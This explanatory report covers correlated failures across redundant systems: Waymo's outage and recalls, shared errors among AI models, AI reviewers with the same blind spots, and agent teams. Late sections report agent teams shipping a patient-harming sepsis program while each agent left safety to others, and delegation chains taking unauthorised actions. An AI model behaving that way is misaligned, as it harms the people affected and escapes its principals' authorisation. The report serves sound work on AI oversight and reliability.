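One obvious remedy is to have different people write each backup program. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in an experiment they published in 1986. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without working together. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor.

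Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently, and eight failed together on a few of those inputs.

Some of the programmers had made the same mistake. Others had made different mistakes that affected the same inputs, because those inputs were hard to handle correctly. Programs written by separate teams can therefore fail on the same inputs. Backup programs may still be useful, since most of the failures in the experiment affected only one program, but multiplying the programs' failure rates greatly underestimates how often they fail together.

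### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars could treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of these junctions that day. But they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a sudden increase in these requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

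*Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a public hearing summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the outage. Waymo had fewer cars in the city than the 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, so some cars must have stopped more than once.

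The cars' shared weakness was their fallback, which was to ask remote staff for help. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, and each answer takes one minute. Five remote staff can answer 300 requests an hour, three times as many as they normally receive. If an outage makes 500 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits 100 minutes. Testing one car would not reveal this delay, because a single car would always get its answer within a minute or so.

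Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote staff it has for each car. A regulator needs that number to judge whether the service can cope with an emergency. An earthquake would be a much harder test, and Axios warned that hundreds of stopped cars could then block emergency crews.

California's April 2026 rules require a company that reports an immobilised car to state whether several of its cars were immobilised at the same time, according to the California State Assembly. The company must also report how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. This lets the state distinguish 60 unrelated breakdowns from one event that stopped 60 cars, although the reports still leave out cars that eventually move off by themselves.

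Agents that refer difficult cases to people can also fail together. If a bank changes the format of its statements overnight, every copy of a bookkeeping agent may ask for help on the same morning. The company running the agents should staff for the busiest hour a shared cause could produce, or make sure the agents can wait safely.

### How often do AI models fail together?

Copies of one model have more in common than Knight and Leveson's students did, because their weights are identical. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two agents failed on the same job, using 18,000 retail and financial jobs such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction against a limit. One agent handed its work to another, and ordinary code checked whether each had followed the rules.

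The first agent always used the same model, a small one from the French company Mistral. The second used that model, a smaller one from Mistral, or one from Google. Each combination did 6,000 jobs:

| Second agent's model | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both would fail if independent | Both failed | Second failed when the first did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% | 92% |
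| Smaller model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% | 97% |
| Different company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% | 87% |

When two agents used the same model, both failed on 90% of the jobs on which either failed. Using different models made their failures less correlated, but using models from different companies made no consistent further difference. Even with another company's model, the second agent failed on most of the jobs that the first had failed.

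A handoff alone could produce this result, since bad work from the first agent may cause the second to fail. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also tested agents that never saw each other's output. Two agents with the same model still both failed on more than 80% of the jobs that at least one of them failed.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for the best current agents. The models were small and failed on more than a third of the jobs, so some jobs may have been too hard for all of them. All the agents also had the same short limit on answer length, which could have caused some shared failures. The experiment is good evidence that the failures of similar models are far from independent, but companies should measure the overlap for their own agents.

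Better models may be even more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

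Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had developed them. Some of this agreement may come from questions whose official answer is wrong, because the most accurate models would tend to agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. But Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted particular jobs.

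They also used those ratings to simulate a job market in which 20 employers each choose a model at random and interview the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen applicants at random. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the difference isn't all error, but an applicant whom one model underrates is much less likely to do better elsewhere.

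### An AI reviewer with the same blind spots

Suppose an agent makes errors in 2% of its tasks, and a second AI model reviews the results. In tests, the reviewer misses 10% of errors. If it does as well on the agent's real errors, the error rate falls to:

2% × 0.10 = 0.2%

But if the reviewer shares the agent's blind spots, it may miss 60% of the agent's own errors:

2% × 0.60 = 1.2%

In 10,000 tasks, 120 errors would get through instead of 20. The company could easily make this mistake if it tested the reviewer only on planted errors, so it should also test it on a sample of the agent's own errors, identified by experts or through customer complaints.

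AI judges can also distort the measured error rate. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company to mark the other models' answers. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer. The overestimate was often largest for models from the judge's own company.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that a Claude model had written. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from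 combining different models.

A different reviewer can also do harm. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, gave two coding models 116 programming problems. One model wrote a solution, then a reviewer could correct it but not run it. The final programs passed hidden tests at these rates:

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by Codex GPT-5.5 |
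|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Codex reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three and broke 13, while Claude's review of its own programs fixed three and broke three. Codex improved its own programs by reviewing them, so a review by the same model can help. Claude's review improved Codex's programs more, but they were still slightly worse than Claude's unreviewed programs and cost about twice as much. A company with access to both models would have done best to have Claude write the code without a review.

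A reviewer that can only accept or reject work can't break it in this way, though it can still reject good work. The reviewers in this experiment also couldn't run the programs. Running them would have provided evidence that didn't depend on either model's judgement.

Voting has similar limits. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models read official web pages and list the hazards of nine chemicals, ten times each. On the seven chemicals with more than one hazard statement, the best model never failed, the middle one failed in 7 of 69 runs and the worst in 30 of 70. A majority vote of the three failed in 1 of 70 runs. Voting protected against the worst model's errors but did not clearly beat the best model. It may still help a company that doesn't know which of its models is best. Nine chemicals are too few for a firm ranking.

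The program that counts the votes can also fail. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated that if it failed 5% of the time, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model. Adding more agents would not help, because they would all depend on the same program.

### When each agent leaves safety to the others

Agents can also fail together because of how they divide their work. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to find at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. No program could meet both goals, so the finished one showed which goal the agents had put first.

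In some runs, a single agent did the job. In others, a manager divided it among eight coders, all using the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases found was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent Claude models and five points or less for two more.

The teams were less likely than the single agent to test the whole program on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix the problem after noticing it. An agent would often finish its own part and treat the harm as somebody else's responsibility. Together, these differences accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage. Another Claude model identified them from the agents' records, and it could have made mistakes.

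Nine agents on one job therefore don't provide nine checks. Neither having the coders review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. This brought the sepsis teams back to about the level of a single agent.

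A test of one agent is also a poor guide to how a team will behave. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, three points, when the job was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and designed both jobs to have conflicting goals, so the gap may differ for other models or jobs. A company should test the team it intends to use, including how the agents divide the work.

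Pan and colleagues cite a related experiment in which longer chains of delegation led to more unauthorised actions, even though the agents completed more of their tasks. A company that counted only completed tasks would have judged the longer chains better.

### Checks, staged updates and limits

A different model is worth trying, but the company should choose it based on which errors it catches rather than who developed it. A conventional program is often a better second check because it doesn't share the model's training. If the AI reviewer in the earlier example misses 120 errors, and half of them are payments to accounts that don't match the supplier's records, a short program could block those 60 and reduce the error rate from 1.2% to 0.6%. The program would not help if the records were wrong, because it and the agent would then fail for the same reason.

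A **staged rollout** gives an update to a few copies first. Suppose a new version of an agent has a fault that makes each copy fail on one day in 100. If the company updates 100 of its 10,000 copies, it has a 63% chance of seeing a failure on the first day and a 99.9% chance within a week. About seven copies would fail in that week, compared with about 700 if the company updated all 10,000.

A staged rollout works well for faults that show up quickly in ordinary work. It would miss a fault that appears only at the end of the tax year or during a power cut, because none of the first 100 copies would have met those conditions. The first copies also have to do typical work, so a company should not try each update only on its easiest customers. The company also needs to control the timing of updates, because it cannot stage a rollout if a supplier replaces the model behind every copy on the same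 day.

A limit on the combined actions of all copies can contain the damage from faults that testing misses. The refund agent described earlier could cost its shop at most $1,500 a day. If 1,000 shops use the same agent, a message that fools one copy will probably fool the others, and the shops could lose $1.5 million in a day. The agent's supplier could prevent a loss that large by tracking total refunds across all the shops. If the shops normally refund a total of $600,000 a day and the supplier stops all automatic refunds at $700,000, an attack can add only about $100,000.

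Such a limit can be tight because independent variation largely cancels out. If each shop's refunds typically vary by $200 from day to day, the total for 1,000 shops varies by only about $6,300. A jump of $100,000 almost certainly has a shared cause, though it may be harmless, such as customers returning unwanted gifts after Christmas.

Stopping every copy is also a shared failure, so the shops need a fallback that can handle all the agents' work at once. Their own staff could do it, because the work is spread over 1,000 shops and would add about 140 minutes a day at each. Waymo's cars, by contrast, all depended on the same remote staff.

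A company can also limit how many copies may do something irreversible in a given period. If an error led all 10,000 copies to delete their backups at midnight, a limit of 100 deletions an hour would leave 99% of the backups intact at one o'clock. Someone would still have to notice the problem during the night, so the company should set an alarm to go off when the copies reach the limit.

### Can the company fix every copy at once?

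The best argument for identical copies is that a company can quickly correct a shared fault in all of them, which nobody can do with human drivers. When Waymo's cars proved likely to enter flooded roads, the company gave all of them an interim update by 20 April 2026, four days before it began a formal recall. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* explains that Waymo didn't need to contact any customers because it owns every car. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, according to The Next Web (2026).

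A quick update does not always fix the problem. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because its cars sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped with their warning lights flashing. It had already updated the software on 17 November and believed the cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. But a school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents later that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

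In November 2026 federal regulators opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's fleet grew considerably that year, so the update may still have reduced the number of incidents per mile, but it did not eliminate the fault.

Waymo was more cautious about closed lanes on freeways, but the problem returned. It first kept its cars off freeways while it looked for the cause, a sensible way to gain time for testing. A recall report from NHTSA (2026), the US vehicle safety regulator, shows that Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways nine days later. That recall covered 3,871 vehicles, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall*.

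In November, days after California barred its cars from freeways, Waymo again recalled them for entering closed freeway lanes (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). It issued a second recall at the same time because cars did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand. This time the recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

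An update can also create a shared failure. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within about 80 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start properly, so people had to repair them by hand.

The ability to fix every copy therefore helps most when a fault first appears in a few copies and does reversible harm. It helps much less if the first failure affects the whole fleet. If 10,000 agents email confidential files to the wrong people on the same morning, even a perfect fix that afternoon will only prevent further mistakes. A company that discovers a dangerous fault should first block the affected actions on every copy, then test the fix on a few copies before releasing it to the rest.
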